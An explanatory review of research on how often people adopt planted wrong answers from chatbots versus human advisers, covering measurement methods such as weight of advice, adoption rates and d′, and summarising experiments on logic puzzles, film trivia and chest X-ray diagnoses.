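# Do People Follow Wrong Advice from Chatbots More than Wrong Advice from Human Experts?

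## What counts as following wrong advice, and how is it measured?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce fluent answers to almost any question. Chatbots sometimes give wrong answers, as do human experts such as doctors, lawyers and engineers, and people act on both. Researchers compare how often people follow wrong answers from each source by running advice-taking experiments. They pick questions to which they know the answer, arrange for an adviser to give a wrong one, and record how people respond. Psychologists have used this format with human advisers since at least the 1990s under the name "judge-advisor system", in which the judge answers a question, hears the adviser's answer, and then answers again.

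In one such trial, *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) asked students about a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day and fills its jar on day 10. Students had to say whether the jar is half full on day 5 or day 9. A student might answer day 9, which is right, and set a confidence slider at 90%. She would then trade messages for up to five minutes with "an advisor", which is OpenAI's GPT-4.5, instructed by the researchers to argue for day 5, before answering again.

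If her second answer is day 5, she has adopted a planted error, a wrong answer the experimenters had the adviser give, and if she stays with day 9, she has overridden it. Following wrong advice is called overreliance, and rejecting right advice is called underreliance. The basic measure is the adoption rate, the share of trials in which the final answer matches the adviser's.

A single switch to day 5 proves very little, because the student might have changed her mind anyway on a second look. A maths teacher arguing for day 5 might have persuaded her just as easily. Or she may tend to follow advice whether it is right or wrong, in which case her switch has little to do with this particular error. Most measures and controls in this field are meant to rule out one of these possibilities.

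### Appreciation, aversion and automation bias

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) introduced its title term for people's tendency to give more weight to advice when they think it comes from an algorithm than when they think the same advice comes from a person. In the first experiment, 202 people guessed a stranger's weight from a photograph, saw the figure 163 pounds, and guessed again. Some were told that an algorithm had computed the figure from earlier participants' estimates, and others were told that it was the average of those estimates. Both descriptions were true, since averaging is a very simple algorithm. Those told it came from an algorithm moved their guesses 45% of the way to the advice on average, compared with 30% for the others.

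The reverse pattern is called algorithm aversion, usually with a citation to 2015 work by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey. Their finding is narrower than its reputation suggests. People became less likely to choose an algorithm after watching it make mistakes, even over a human forecaster who did worse. Logg and colleagues point out that participants in the control conditions of the same studies chose the algorithm more often than the human. Researchers in the field share the misreading, and they predicted aversion when Logg's team asked them to predict the outcome of one of the team's own experiments.

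Automation bias means accepting an automated recommendation despite evidence against it. A pilot who trusts a faulty warning light over his instruments shows automation bias, even if he would have trusted a mistaken co-pilot just as much.

Automation bias involves following a machine's error, with no comparison to human advice, while research on algorithm appreciation makes that comparison without involving an error. In an experiment by Logg and colleagues, people estimated the weight of a stranger in a photograph. The stranger weighed 164 pounds and the advice was off by one pound, so relying on it heavily was sensible. The human advice also came from a crowd of laypeople rather than experts. An experiment like this therefore cannot be cited to show that people prefer a machine's mistakes to an expert's.

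### How far an estimate moves

When the answer is a number, researchers use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first estimates 100, hears advice of 160 and settles on 130 has moved 30 of the 60 units towards the advice, which gives a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted the adviser's number. Values fall outside this range when people move away from the advice or overshoot it, and Logg and colleagues followed earlier research in setting these to 0 or 1. For comparison, they report that people in earlier studies typically moved 30–35% of the way towards another person's estimate, although someone who hears one randomly chosen adviser would generally do better to move halfway.

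The formula can give extreme values when the advice is close to the first estimate, because the denominator is then close to zero. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) showed crowdworkers photographs of jars of chickpeas or jellybeans, along with advice from GPT-4o. One person first estimated 600, read advice of 544 and finished at 4,480, which gives a weight of about −69. They excluded such outliers. They also found that the weights tended to cluster at the two ends, because many people ignored the advice and many others copied it. An average weight of 0.5 can therefore come from a group in which hardly anybody moved halfway towards the advice.

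To turn the weight into a yes-or-no measure of reliance, researchers must also choose how far a person has to move towards the advice. In the jar trials that Bo and colleagues analysed, people relied on the advice 79.7% of the time if any movement towards it counts, 60.7% if they must move more than halfway, and 32.7% if they must move almost all the way.

When people estimate a number, giving heavy weight to wrong advice is not always overreliance. It is overreliance only when the advice is worse than the person's own first guess. One of the jars held 856 jellybeans. If a person guesses 300, is told 600 and moves to 450, her weight of advice is 0.5. The advice was badly wrong, but it cut her error from 556 beans to 406, and Bo and colleagues reasonably count such a move as good reliance. Questions with a few fixed options avoid this problem but have others.

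### Whether a choice switches

When participants choose from fixed options, each trial falls into one of four cases, depending on whether the participant's first answer was right and whether the advice was right.

| First answer | Advice | What the final answer can show |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Switching to the advice is overreliance; staying is a justified override |
| Wrong | Right | Switching to the advice is a useful correction; staying is underreliance |
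| Right | Right | Nothing about reliance, since the person already agreed |
| Wrong | Wrong | Nothing if both gave the same wrong answer; if the wrong answers differ, switching swaps one error for another |

The outcomes in the top two rows have established names. For example, *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses "correct self-reliance" for keeping a right answer against wrong advice, and "incorrect self-reliance" for keeping a wrong answer against right advice. Researchers disagree about the bottom rows. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies and found ten that measure only whether the final answer follows right advice and avoids wrong advice. Under that approach, people over-rely if they start with a wrong answer, get the same wrong answer from the machine and keep it. Another ten studies exclude such cases because nobody can tell whether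 the advice affected the answer.

The adoption rate depends heavily on whether it includes people who already agreed with the adviser. Suppose 100 people answer the sourdough question and then hear an argument for day 5. Forty had already said day 5 and keep their answer. Of the sixty who had said day 9, fifteen switch. The final answer matches the adviser's in 55 cases, so the adoption rate is 55%. Among the people who disagreed with the adviser, it is 15 out of 60, or 25%. Both figures are correct, so an adoption rate means little without its denominator. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) uses the stricter measure, defining reliance as the probability that the decision-maker takes the AI's recommendation given that it differs from the human one.

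Even when advice differs from a person's first answer, researchers can disagree about whether to count a switch from one wrong answer to another. Bo and colleagues gave people two hard questions from the American law school admission test, each with five options. People got only 36% right before any advice, so wrong advice often went to someone who had already chosen a different wrong answer. The researchers counted a switch between wrong answers as overreliance because the person gained nothing from it. Someone who cares about harm rather than gullibility might leave those switches out.

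Two cruder measures are also common. The agreement fraction is the share of final answers that match the advice, and the switch fraction is the share of first answers that people change after seeing the advice. Each appears in eight of the 22 studies reviewed by Raees and Papangelis. Neither separates right advice from wrong, so a high value may mean that people are sensibly following a good adviser.

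All of these measures require participants to answer before they see the advice, and 20 of the 22 studies collect that first answer. Others show the question and the advice together. Bo and colleagues avoided that format because crowdworkers who haven't thought about a problem may accept whatever appears, which can inflate overreliance. People tend to defend an answer they have committed to, but someone who turns to a chatbot at home often has no answer yet, so adoption rates from the usual two-step format could well be too low for that kind of use.

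Then there is chance. People who are unsure will sometimes change their answer with no adviser present, and an experiment must not credit those changes to the advice. For questions with two options, Jones and colleagues set the baseline at

(1 − c) / 2

where c is the person's confidence in the first answer, from 0 to 1. One way to read the formula is to treat c as the chance that she holds firmly to her answer. The rest of the time, with probability 1 − c, she guesses afresh, and half of those guesses land on the other option. Somebody who is certain never switches by chance. Somebody with c = 0.2 would switch 40% of the time.

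The baseline affects how an adoption rate should be interpreted. In their first experiment, Jones and colleagues used a question people felt very unsure about, and the baseline averaged 40%. In the third, they chose a question each person had already answered correctly and confidently, and the baseline fell to about 2.8%. An adoption rate of 45% would be only slightly above the baseline in the first experiment but far above it in the third. The formula assumes that the confidence people report on the slider is accurate. When the researchers tested their questions beforehand, students reported 64% confidence on average but got only 47% right, so the slider may well overstate how firmly people hold their views. If so, the baseline would be too low and the adviser would look more persuasive than it was. Having a separate group answer twice with no adviser would directly measure how often people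 change their answers on their own.

### The comparison needs four cells

To compare chatbots with experts, an experiment needs to randomly assign people to receive either right or wrong advice from either a chatbot or an expert.

If a study reports that people adopted 70% of a chatbot's wrong answers, that may simply be the rate for any confident adviser on hard questions. A comparison requires an expert who gives the same wrong answers. If people adopted 50% of the expert's, the chatbot's rate would be 20 points higher, but the reason would still be unclear. If people also follow the chatbot's right answers more often than the expert's, they may just be more inclined to follow chatbots, whatever the quality of the advice. If they follow its right answers no more often, they are worse at catching the chatbot's errors. These explanations call for different remedies, and a study can only separate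 them by also measuring how often people follow right advice from each source.

Few experiments test both right and wrong advice from both chatbots and human experts. The photograph study by Logg and colleagues covers at most two of these four conditions, both with good advice, and its human advice came from a crowd. The fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues tested right and wrong answers from both a language model and human advisers, but the human advisers were other participants recruited online. They had no special knowledge of the questions, and on 48% of trials they had to argue against their own answer.

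In experiments with several trials, the advisers should also have matching track records, meaning that each has been right equally often in the person's earlier trials. If the chatbot was right on all four earlier questions and the expert on only two, a difference in how often people follow them on the fifth may reflect what people have learned about each adviser rather than their attitude to machines.

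The two experiments also differ in what they change. Logg and colleagues tested whether the source label itself influences people, by keeping the advice fixed and changing what participants were told about who gave it. Jones and colleagues changed the author and called every adviser "an advisor". Their experiment tests whether chatbots' writing influences people more than humans' writing does, but it doesn't separate the effects of length, fluency, subject knowledge and any other differences between them. If chatbots argue better, changing the author could have a large effect even if changing the label has none. A regulator deciding whether to make chatbots identify themselves needs the label result, but a hospital choosing between a chatbot and a telephone line staffed by nurses needs to know what happens when the label and the author both change.

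It is hard to change the author of advice without people noticing. In the fourth experiment, the language model's messages had a median length of 237 characters, compared with 56 for the humans' messages, and 94% of the people who had talked to the model correctly judged it to be an AI despite the neutral label. A cleaner design would vary author and label independently, showing a chatbot's text and an expert's text under both names, in right and wrong versions. But running eight conditions is expensive, and the experts would have to be willing to write wrong advice.

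### Telling right from wrong, or just going along

Discrimination is how much more often a person follows right advice than wrong advice from the same adviser. Willingness to follow is the person's general tendency to accept the adviser's answers, right or wrong. Signal detection theory, which psychologists first applied to tasks such as spotting a faint signal in noise, can be used to measure the two separately. It assumes that each piece of advice seems more or less plausible to the listener. Right advice seems more plausible on average, but there is a good deal of overlap. The listener follows any advice that seems plausible enough to pass a threshold. In this model, discrimination is the distance between the average plausibility of right advice and that of wrong advice, and willingness to follow depends on how low the threshold is.

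The standard formula is

d′ = z(rate for right advice) − z(rate for wrong advice)

where z turns a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(90%) is about 1.28. The average of the two z values can serve as the measure of willingness. (Textbooks reverse its sign and call it response bias.) Here is an invented example.

| Adviser | Follow right advice | Follow wrong advice | Discrimination (d′) | Willingness to follow |
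|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 90% | 70% | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Expert | 80% | 50% | 0.84 | 0.42 |

People follow the chatbot's wrong answers 20 percentage points more often than the expert's, though their discrimination is nearly the same for both. If their willingness stayed at the chatbot's 0.90 and their discrimination rose to the expert's 0.84, they would still follow 68% to 69% of the chatbot's wrong answers. The difference in discrimination therefore accounts for one or two points of the gap, and their greater willingness to follow the chatbot accounts for the rest.

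That conclusion depends on the formula. Subtraction gives 20 points of discrimination for the chatbot (90 minus 70) and 30 for the expert, which looks like a real difference. Bo and colleagues divide instead, which would give 1.29 for the chatbot and 1.6 for the expert. d′ doesn't change when people merely become more or less willing to follow advice, but only if the bell-curve model is right and both curves have the same width. One pair of percentages per adviser is not enough to test those assumptions. Readers can calculate each measure if a study reports the raw rates for all four cells, but papers often report only one measure.

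d′ cannot be calculated directly for people who follow all of the right advice or none of the wrong advice, because z is infinite at 100% and at 0%. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which uses d′ to measure how well people tell AI teammates from human ones, applies a common correction that adds 0.5 to the count and 1 to the number of trials. Someone who follows four right answers out of four then scores 4.5 out of 5, or 90%. With so few trials, the correction determines much of the result.

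Real data show why the separation matters. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets with over 41,000 decisions, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. All the advice came from AI systems, not humans. When people had disagreed with the AI, they rejected its advice 80% of the time if it was wrong, but took it only 34% of the time if it was right. They were mostly sticking to their first answer. Putting the two pooled rates into the formula gives a d′ of roughly 0.4, which is poor. If the datasets had contained only wrong advice, the 80% rejection rate would have made people look good at catching the AI's errors.

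### Ways to plant an error

Experimenters have several ways to obtain wrong advice, and the choice affects what an adoption rate means.

Scripted answers give experimenters the most control, because they can show participants identical words and attribute them to either a chatbot or an expert. Bo and colleagues generated right and wrong advice in advance and drew from it at random. In one arm of their third experiment, Jones and colleagues displayed a single line stating that a given option was correct, with no reasons. But participants can't ask follow-up questions, and the replies might have helped them catch the mistake or persuaded them to accept it. The experimenter also decides how plausible the error is, and real errors may be more or less plausible.

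A live model instructed to argue for a wrong answer can respond to participants, but it may also abandon its position. Jones and colleagues told theirs to persuade people of the assigned answer and permitted it to lie. It still gave up its position in 8% of the conversations in which that position was false, compared with one of the 1,467 in which it was true. The rate was highest on the sourdough question, where the model conceded 54% of the time that day 5 made no sense. A concession makes a trial with wrong advice more like a trial with right advice, which lowers the adoption rate. Removing the questions that cause this, as the researchers did before their fourth experiment, solves the problem but leaves only falsehoods that are easier to defend. Participants also each read different text. Finally, a model told to argue for a wrong answer may be more or less persuasive than one that makes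 a mistake unintentionally. Jones and colleagues suggest that advisers might do better with inadvertent errors.

Researchers can avoid instructions by finding questions that a model gets wrong on its own. The errors are then natural, including any false confidence in the wording. But right and wrong advice then come from different questions. If the questions the model gets wrong are also harder for people, a high adoption rate may be due more to the questions than to the adviser. An expert may also not make the same mistakes, which would leave no wrong expert advice for comparison. These errors also don't stay available for long, because companies replace their models. Jones and colleagues had to run their fourth experiment on GPT-5 because OpenAI had deprecated GPT-4.5.

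Finally, an analyst can take records of real advice and pick out the cases where it was wrong, as Berger and colleagues did. The advice in their datasets was right 77% of the time, which is more realistic than an adviser who is wrong half the time. However, the errors were not assigned at random, and they cluster on hard cases. When the AI was wrong and one person had been right, a second person who had seen no advice gave the AI's wrong answer 53% of the time. Someone whose final answer matches the AI's mistake may therefore have reached it without being influenced by the AI.

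It is harder to get a human adviser to give wrong advice than to get a program to do it. An expert can read from a script, but in a live conversation he has to argue convincingly for a claim he may know to be false. In the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, human advisers gave up their assigned position in 39 of 614 conversations, and the language model did so in none of 702. If people adopt wrong answers from one more often than from the other, part of the difference could therefore come from how consistently each adviser defended the wrong answer.

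## How often do people adopt a chatbot's wrong answers?

In two large series of experiments in 2026, researchers planted errors in a chatbot and recorded how people answered with its help. Neither series had a human adviser, so the results can show how often people adopt a chatbot's errors, but not whether they would adopt an expert's errors less often. Both papers came out as preprints.

### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

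Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three preregistered experiments with 1,372 people. They used the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles that Shane Frederick introduced in 2005. The best-known puzzle asks how much a ball costs if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people think of 10 cents at once, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents. Each puzzle has a wrong answer that comes to mind quickly but that a bit of arithmetic can rule out. The sourdough question that Jones and colleagues used has the same structure as another of Frederick's puzzles. Shaw and Nave gave people seven reworded puzzles because many people have seen the originals.

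In their first experiment, 359 people took the test in a university laboratory, 121 of them alone and 238 with a chat window running OpenAI's GPT-4o. Shaw says in The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on “Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial”* (2026) that participants were told they had access to ChatGPT and could use it however they liked. They didn't know that hidden instructions controlled its answers about the puzzle they were working on. The chatbot randomly gave either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, confidently and with a short explanation. It behaved normally on any other subject.

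People opened the chat on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they gave the chatbot's answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% of the time if it was wrong, a discrimination (d′) of about 0.6. Across all the puzzles for which the chatbot had a wrong answer ready, including those on which people never opened the chat, they adopted that answer about 42% of the time.

People working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. People with the chat window got 71.0% right when the chatbot was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. These figures include puzzles on which they left the window closed. After the test, people with the chat window rated their confidence at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 for people working alone. Those who happened to face more wrong answers were not reliably less confident.

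### How many would have been wrong anyway?

The 79.8% includes people who already had the chatbot's wrong answer in mind, so it isn't the share of people whom the chatbot misled. Participants gave no answer before consulting the chatbot, and many would have made the planted error on their own. People working alone got 54% of the puzzles wrong, and Shaw says that wrong answers on this test are generally the tempting ones.

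The drop in accuracy gives a rough estimate of the chatbot's own influence. Access to a chatbot set to give wrong answers lowered accuracy by 14.3 points, from 45.8% to 31.5%, though people chose to open it on only 52.8% of those puzzles. If the chatbot had no effect when it stayed closed, the whole loss came from the puzzles on which people opened it, where accuracy fell by 14.3 / 0.528, or about 27 points. People still got up to 20% of those puzzles right, so they would have got about 47% right alone. The chatbot therefore led people to get wrong roughly six in ten of the puzzles they would otherwise have got right, which is a large share but well below 79.8%.

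People chose whether to open the chat, and those who reported more trust in AI opened it more often. They also adopted its wrong answers more often when they opened it. (They filled in the trust questionnaire after the puzzles, so using the chatbot may have affected the trust they reported.) The 79.8% therefore describes people who were inclined to ask. The comparison of accuracy doesn't have this problem, because Shaw and Nave assigned the chat window at random and counted everyone who had it, whether or not they opened it.

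The use of trick questions could have raised or lowered the adoption rate, and it's hard to say which. The researchers instructed GPT-4o to give tempting wrong answers, which probably fooled more people than an arbitrary error, such as a price of 37 cents for the ball, would have. Errors in everyday use may be easier to spot. But wrong answers to these puzzles are also unusually easy to check. Adding up the two prices takes a few seconds and no special knowledge, whereas a wrong answer about a drug dose or a tax rule can be impossible to catch without looking it up.

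### Time limits, payment and feedback

In the second and third experiments, everyone had the chat window on every puzzle except one, randomly placed, which they had to solve alone. In the second experiment, with 485 people, about half had 30 seconds for each puzzle. In the third, with 450 people, about half earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had got it right.

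The adoption rates below count only puzzles on which people opened the chat.

| Group | Adopted right answers | Adopted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, in the laboratory | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| Second experiment, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% |
| Second experiment, 30 seconds per puzzle | 67.4% | 72.3% |
| Third experiment, no payment or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% |
| Third experiment, payment and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% |

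Shaw and Nave expected time pressure to push people towards the chatbot, but hurried people opened the chat no more often than people with unlimited time. Time pressure did lower accuracy on the puzzle they solved alone, from 46.9% to 32.6%. The table shows hardly any change in how often people adopted wrong answers. Hurried people adopted fewer right answers, perhaps because some ran out of time after asking. However, a later analysis in the same paper implies that the hurried group adopted 80% of wrong answers rather than 72.3%, so the effect of time pressure on adoption is unclear.

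Payment with feedback had a much larger effect. People adopted fewer wrong answers and slightly more right ones, so they had not simply become warier of the chatbot. Calculated from these rates, discrimination (d′) rose from about 0.3 to 1.2, while willingness to follow fell only from 1.0 to 0.8. This experiment can't show whether the money or the feedback caused the change, since the same people received both. The feedback also showed them that the chatbot was often wrong, which money alone would not have done.

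Payment and feedback improved people's answers both when they worked alone and when the chatbot was wrong, but did not narrow the gap between the two. With payment and feedback, the same people got 64.2% right on the puzzle they solved alone and 45.5% right when the chatbot was set to be wrong, a loss of 19 points. Without payment and feedback, the figures were 42.4% and 30.7%, a loss of 12 points. Each person solved only one puzzle alone, so the difference between the two losses could be noise.

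Participants in this experiment also rated their confidence after every puzzle. Confidence averaged 82 with the chat window and 78 without it, and was no lower when the chatbot was set to be wrong. People were still more often right when they felt more confident.

Shaw and Nave also pooled all their data, including 81 people who took the first experiment online. When people opened the chat and got a wrong answer, they accepted it 73.2% of the time. They overruled it and solved the puzzle 19.7% of the time, and overruled it but still got the puzzle wrong 7.1% of the time. The pooled adoption rate is lower than the 79.8% from the first experiment's laboratory group because it also includes the second experiment, where adoption was lower, and the group with payment and feedback, who accepted fewer than 60% of wrong answers. A figure between 75% and 80% better describes how people behave when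 they get no reward for a correct answer.

### What "cognitive surrender" adds

Shaw and Nave interpret these results as "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny in place of one's own intuition and reasoning. They contrast this with cognitive offloading, in which people hand a specific task to a tool, such as a calculator, but stay in charge of the reasoning. Their broader theory adds AI as System 3 to psychologists' common division of thinking into fast intuition and slow deliberation, which Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* popularized as System 1 and System 2.

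The experiments recorded people's answers, though, not how closely they checked the chatbot's. The pooled analysis counts every adopted wrong answer as surrender. Suppose one person works through the bat-and-ball puzzle, mistakenly gets 10 cents and finds that the chatbot agrees, while another asks the chatbot straight away and copies its answer. Only the second has surrendered in Shaw and Nave's sense, but the data are the same for both. The label "offloading" fits even less well, because it is applied to people who overruled the chatbot and solved the puzzle themselves.

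The effect of payment and feedback suggests that many people could have caught the errors but hadn't tried. That fits the theory, but it also fits a simpler explanation that needs no third system of thought, which is that people trust a source that is usually right and don't bother to check it. Nave himself told The Capitol Forum that it makes sense to surrender to an AI when it is right. Whether it is reasonable to follow a usually reliable source is a separate question from how often people do it.

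### Giving up on "I don't know"

People who are unsure can also decline to answer. Shaw and Nave did not measure this, but it was the main outcome in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026). In five experiments with 3,132 people recruited online, the researchers asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham* and Asenath's pet in *Joseph: King of Dreams*. People rarely write about such details online, so a language model is likely to make up an answer. The researchers used StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash, which got the questions wrong almost every time. Its answers for Asenath's pet were a monkey, a falcon or a dove, but she has a cat. Participants never saw the model's name.

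The researchers counted people as suspending judgment if they declined to answer by writing "I don't know", leaving a blank or typing at random, but not if they made a hesitant guess such as "green?". In the first experiment, with 314 people, those without AI suspended judgment on 36% of the questions, compared with 6% for those who could ask the model. The model failed to reply to about one request in ten, so the researchers repeated the experiment with 310 new people, using stored answers from the first round. The gap grew, with rates of 44% without AI and 3% with it.

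The three later experiments also scored the answers. Among people with no money at stake, those without AI got 27.5% right and those with it got 9.2%. One of these experiments also asked people how confident they were after each question. Their confidence averaged 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it.

Marcoccia and colleagues don't report an adoption rate, but participants' scores were close to what they would have been if everyone had copied the AI. One or two of the stored answers were right. One of the three answers about a cartoon turtle was that it is green, which is correct according to the researchers' answer key. One of the three about the football uniform was white with blue trim, and the correct answer in the key is white. Someone who copied every stored answer would get about 6% right on average, or 11% if "white with blue trim" counts as correct. The groups that had AI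 and no payment got between 7% and 10.5% right. Some people no doubt gave their own answers, but few of those can have been right.

Few people remember the colour of a turtle in a minor animated film, and those who have no idea lose nothing by repeating a chatbot's answer. That may explain much of the disappearance of "I don't know", but it doesn't explain the loss of right answers. Without AI, people got 27.5% right, whether from memory or by guessing that turtles are green. With AI, that share fell by about two thirds. The loss is close to the roughly six in ten from the logic puzzles, although the questions and the model were quite different. People also couldn't check their answers to these questions by thinking harder, whereas they could with the puzzles.

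Step 3.5 Flash is also a weaker model than the ones many people use. In July 2026 the researchers put the same questions to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. All three gave the wrong answer about the car that a character drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*, but they were often right on the other questions, and all three answered the one about the cat correctly. The 9.2% therefore doesn't show how well people would do with a current chatbot. It is better evidence of what happens when a chatbot is wrong, and a stronger model might make that worse, because people who rarely see an error have less reason to look for one. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested a model that is usually right.

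### Money at stake, and advice nobody asked for

In the last three experiments, half of the participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for suspending judgment. Under that rule, answering earns money on average only if the answer is more likely right than wrong. The researchers predicted that this incentive would make people suspend judgment more often, and that AI would weaken the effect.

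In the first of these experiments, with 812 people, payment made no reliable difference to suspension. The rate stayed at 1–2% with AI, and without AI it was 17% unpaid and 21% paid. The researchers suspected that people had forgotten about the money, so they reminded the next 843 participants before every question. With these reminders, suspension rose with payment from 2% to 8% with AI and from 32% to 41% without it. Contrary to the prediction, AI did not significantly weaken the effect of payment in any of the three experiments.

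Paid participants also asked the AI for help less often. In the experiment with reminders, they asked on an average of 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 for unpaid participants. They got 16.0% of answers right, compared with 10.5% for unpaid participants, but this was still well below the 27% that paid participants got right without AI.

In the final experiment, which had 853 participants, people could not choose whether to ask the AI. Those in the AI groups saw a stored answer beside every question, much as some search engines now put an AI summary above the results. In the table below, the share of wrong answers is 100% minus the other two columns.

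| Group in the final experiment | "I don't know" | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payment | 34.5% | 27.1% | 38.4% |
| AI answer shown, no payment | 1.2% | 7.2% | 91.6% |
| No AI, payment | 39.3% | 27.1% | 33.6% |
| AI answer shown, payment | 7.1% | 14.3% | 78.6% |

Without payment, showing the AI's answer raised the share of wrong answers from 38% to 92%. About 33 points of that increase came out of "I don't know" and 20 out of right answers. Payment doubled the share of right answers among people who saw the advice, and it made no difference to people who didn't. (One sentence in the paper has this the wrong way round and says that payment helped when advice was unavailable. The paper's own figures show otherwise.)

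This experiment also addresses the worry about people who choose to consult AI. Everyone in the AI groups saw the advice, including those who would never have asked for it, and the results were much the same as before. In Dolan's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds* (2026), Shaw warns researchers that displaying an AI answer is not the same as letting people decide whether and how to consult a live assistant. He's right that researchers can't learn from a displayed answer whether people would ask or what they would type, but whether people had asked for the advice made little difference to suspension of judgment. A displayed answer raises a different doubt, because participants may assume that the researchers are vouching for it.

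The sums were small, and larger ones might have had more effect, but they weren't trivial next to a base payment of 30 pence. Under the payment rule, the average paid participant who saw the AI's answers would have lost about 39 cents over the six questions, compared with 4 cents for one who didn't see them. Shaw and Nave got a bigger response with 20 cents per right answer, but they also gave feedback and used puzzles that people can solve with more effort. Effort doesn't help much with questions about a film one has never seen, where the sensible answer is "I don't know". Few people who saw the AI's answers said that, even with money at stake.

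In the study by Marcoccia and colleagues, paid participants with AI available seem to have answered because they believed what the chatbot told them. Their confidence averaged 73.5%, and the payment rule made an answer worth the risk at anything above 50%, so they had no need to lower their standards. Marcoccia and colleagues instead suggest that a fluent chatbot answer makes people willing to commit themselves with less certainty. The paid participants without AI look more reckless, since their confidence averaged only 37.7% and they still answered nearly four questions in five.

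### The missing human adviser

Both series compare a chatbot's advice with no advice, so they can't separate the effect of AI from the effect of any confident answer. A maths teacher who argued that the ball costs 10 cents might also have persuaded four people in five.

Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) contrasts human experts, who qualify their advice and sometimes admit that they don't know, with AI, which Shaw describes as confident and short on signs of doubt. That may be true of everyday advice, but Shaw and Nave didn't test it. The confidence of their chatbot's wrong answers also came from its hidden instructions, which a human adviser could follow too. If the confident tone persuades people, an equally confident expert should be equally persuasive, and a chatbot that hedged should be less so. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*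 (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human-like, adds that Shaw and Nave also didn't test whether human-like cues cause people to adopt the chatbot's wrong answers.

Capraro makes a similar comparison in IBM's *Why wrong AI advice makes people more certain*. He says that people usually combine a human adviser's opinion with their own and move only partway towards it, whereas his participants seemed to leave the judgment entirely to the AI. But the finding about human advisers comes from numerical estimates by people who have already made a first guess. There is no answer partway between a cat and a monkey, and many of Capraro's participants probably had no first guess to move from. A fair comparison would show people the same stored answers under a film critic's name.

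## Is the same wrong answer followed more under a chatbot's name than under an expert's?

In most experiments that change only the label saying who gave the advice, people used the advice about equally often whether it was attributed to a machine or a human. One small study found that people deferred to a chatbot twice as often as to a human, but it didn't separate wrong advice from right, and its human adviser wasn't an expert.

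None of the experiments below combines a chatbot label, an expert label and planted errors, so the evidence for an answer is indirect.

### Wrong diagnoses from "CHEST-AI" and "Dr. S. Johnson"

In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave diagnostic advice to 265 doctors in the United States and Canada. Of these, 138 were radiologists and 127 worked in internal or emergency medicine, where doctors often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each doctor reviewed eight cases, each with an X-ray, a short patient history and a suggested diagnosis. Human experts wrote all the advice, which was right in six cases and deliberately wrong in two.

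Some doctors read that the advice came from CHEST-AI, a deep-learning model, and others that it came from Dr. S. Johnson, an experienced radiologist. The researchers described both as performing as well as experts. The study predates ChatGPT, and CHEST-AI was supposedly a program for reading images, so the doctors couldn't ask it questions.

The doctors saw the advice together with the case, then accepted the diagnosis, accepted it with a slight modification, or rejected it and wrote their own. When the advice was wrong, the researchers scored any rejection as a correct diagnosis, even if the doctor's alternative was also wrong. The reported "diagnostic accuracy" on those cases is therefore the share of wrong advice that doctors rejected.

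The adoption rates here are calculated from the published figures, because the paper doesn't state them directly. Radiologists accepted about half of the wrong advice. Of them, 27.5% accepted both pieces and 28.3% rejected both, so the other 44.2% accepted one. The remaining rates are calculated from the difference in accuracy between doctors given right advice and those given wrong advice, which was 40 points among radiologists and 38 points among the other doctors.

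| Doctors | Accepted right advice | Accepted wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 90% | 50% |
| Internal and emergency medicine | 75% | 62% |

These rates include doctors who would have made the same mistake without advice. Over all eight cases, the less specialised doctors agreed with about 72% of the advice, compared with 80% for radiologists, although Gaube and colleagues write that the less specialised doctors had a stronger tendency to agree. The less specialised doctors were worse at telling right advice from wrong, with a discrimination score (d′) of about 0.4, compared with 1.3 for radiologists.

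The name on the advice made no significant difference to accuracy in either group. The researchers also tested whether the name mattered more when the advice was wrong than when it was right, and found no reliable difference (p = 0.39 for radiologists and 0.11 for the other group).

Laypeople looking for broken bones behaved much the same way in a newer experiment by van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues (2025), reported in *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*. The 46 participants saw X-rays of arms, legs, hands and feet, each with a verdict of one or two words labeled "AI" or "Other participants". The researchers set the verdicts and made about a third of them wrong. Each participant saw 196 images twice, once under each label, for a total of about 18,000 decisions.

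People agreed with 82% of the right verdicts and 26% of the wrong ones, and the name attached to a verdict had no detectable effect on how often they agreed. They followed wrong advice less often than the doctors did, probably because the researchers had picked the fractures that were easiest to see. In a second experiment, the researchers attributed the human verdicts to expert radiologists, and they report that the key findings held.

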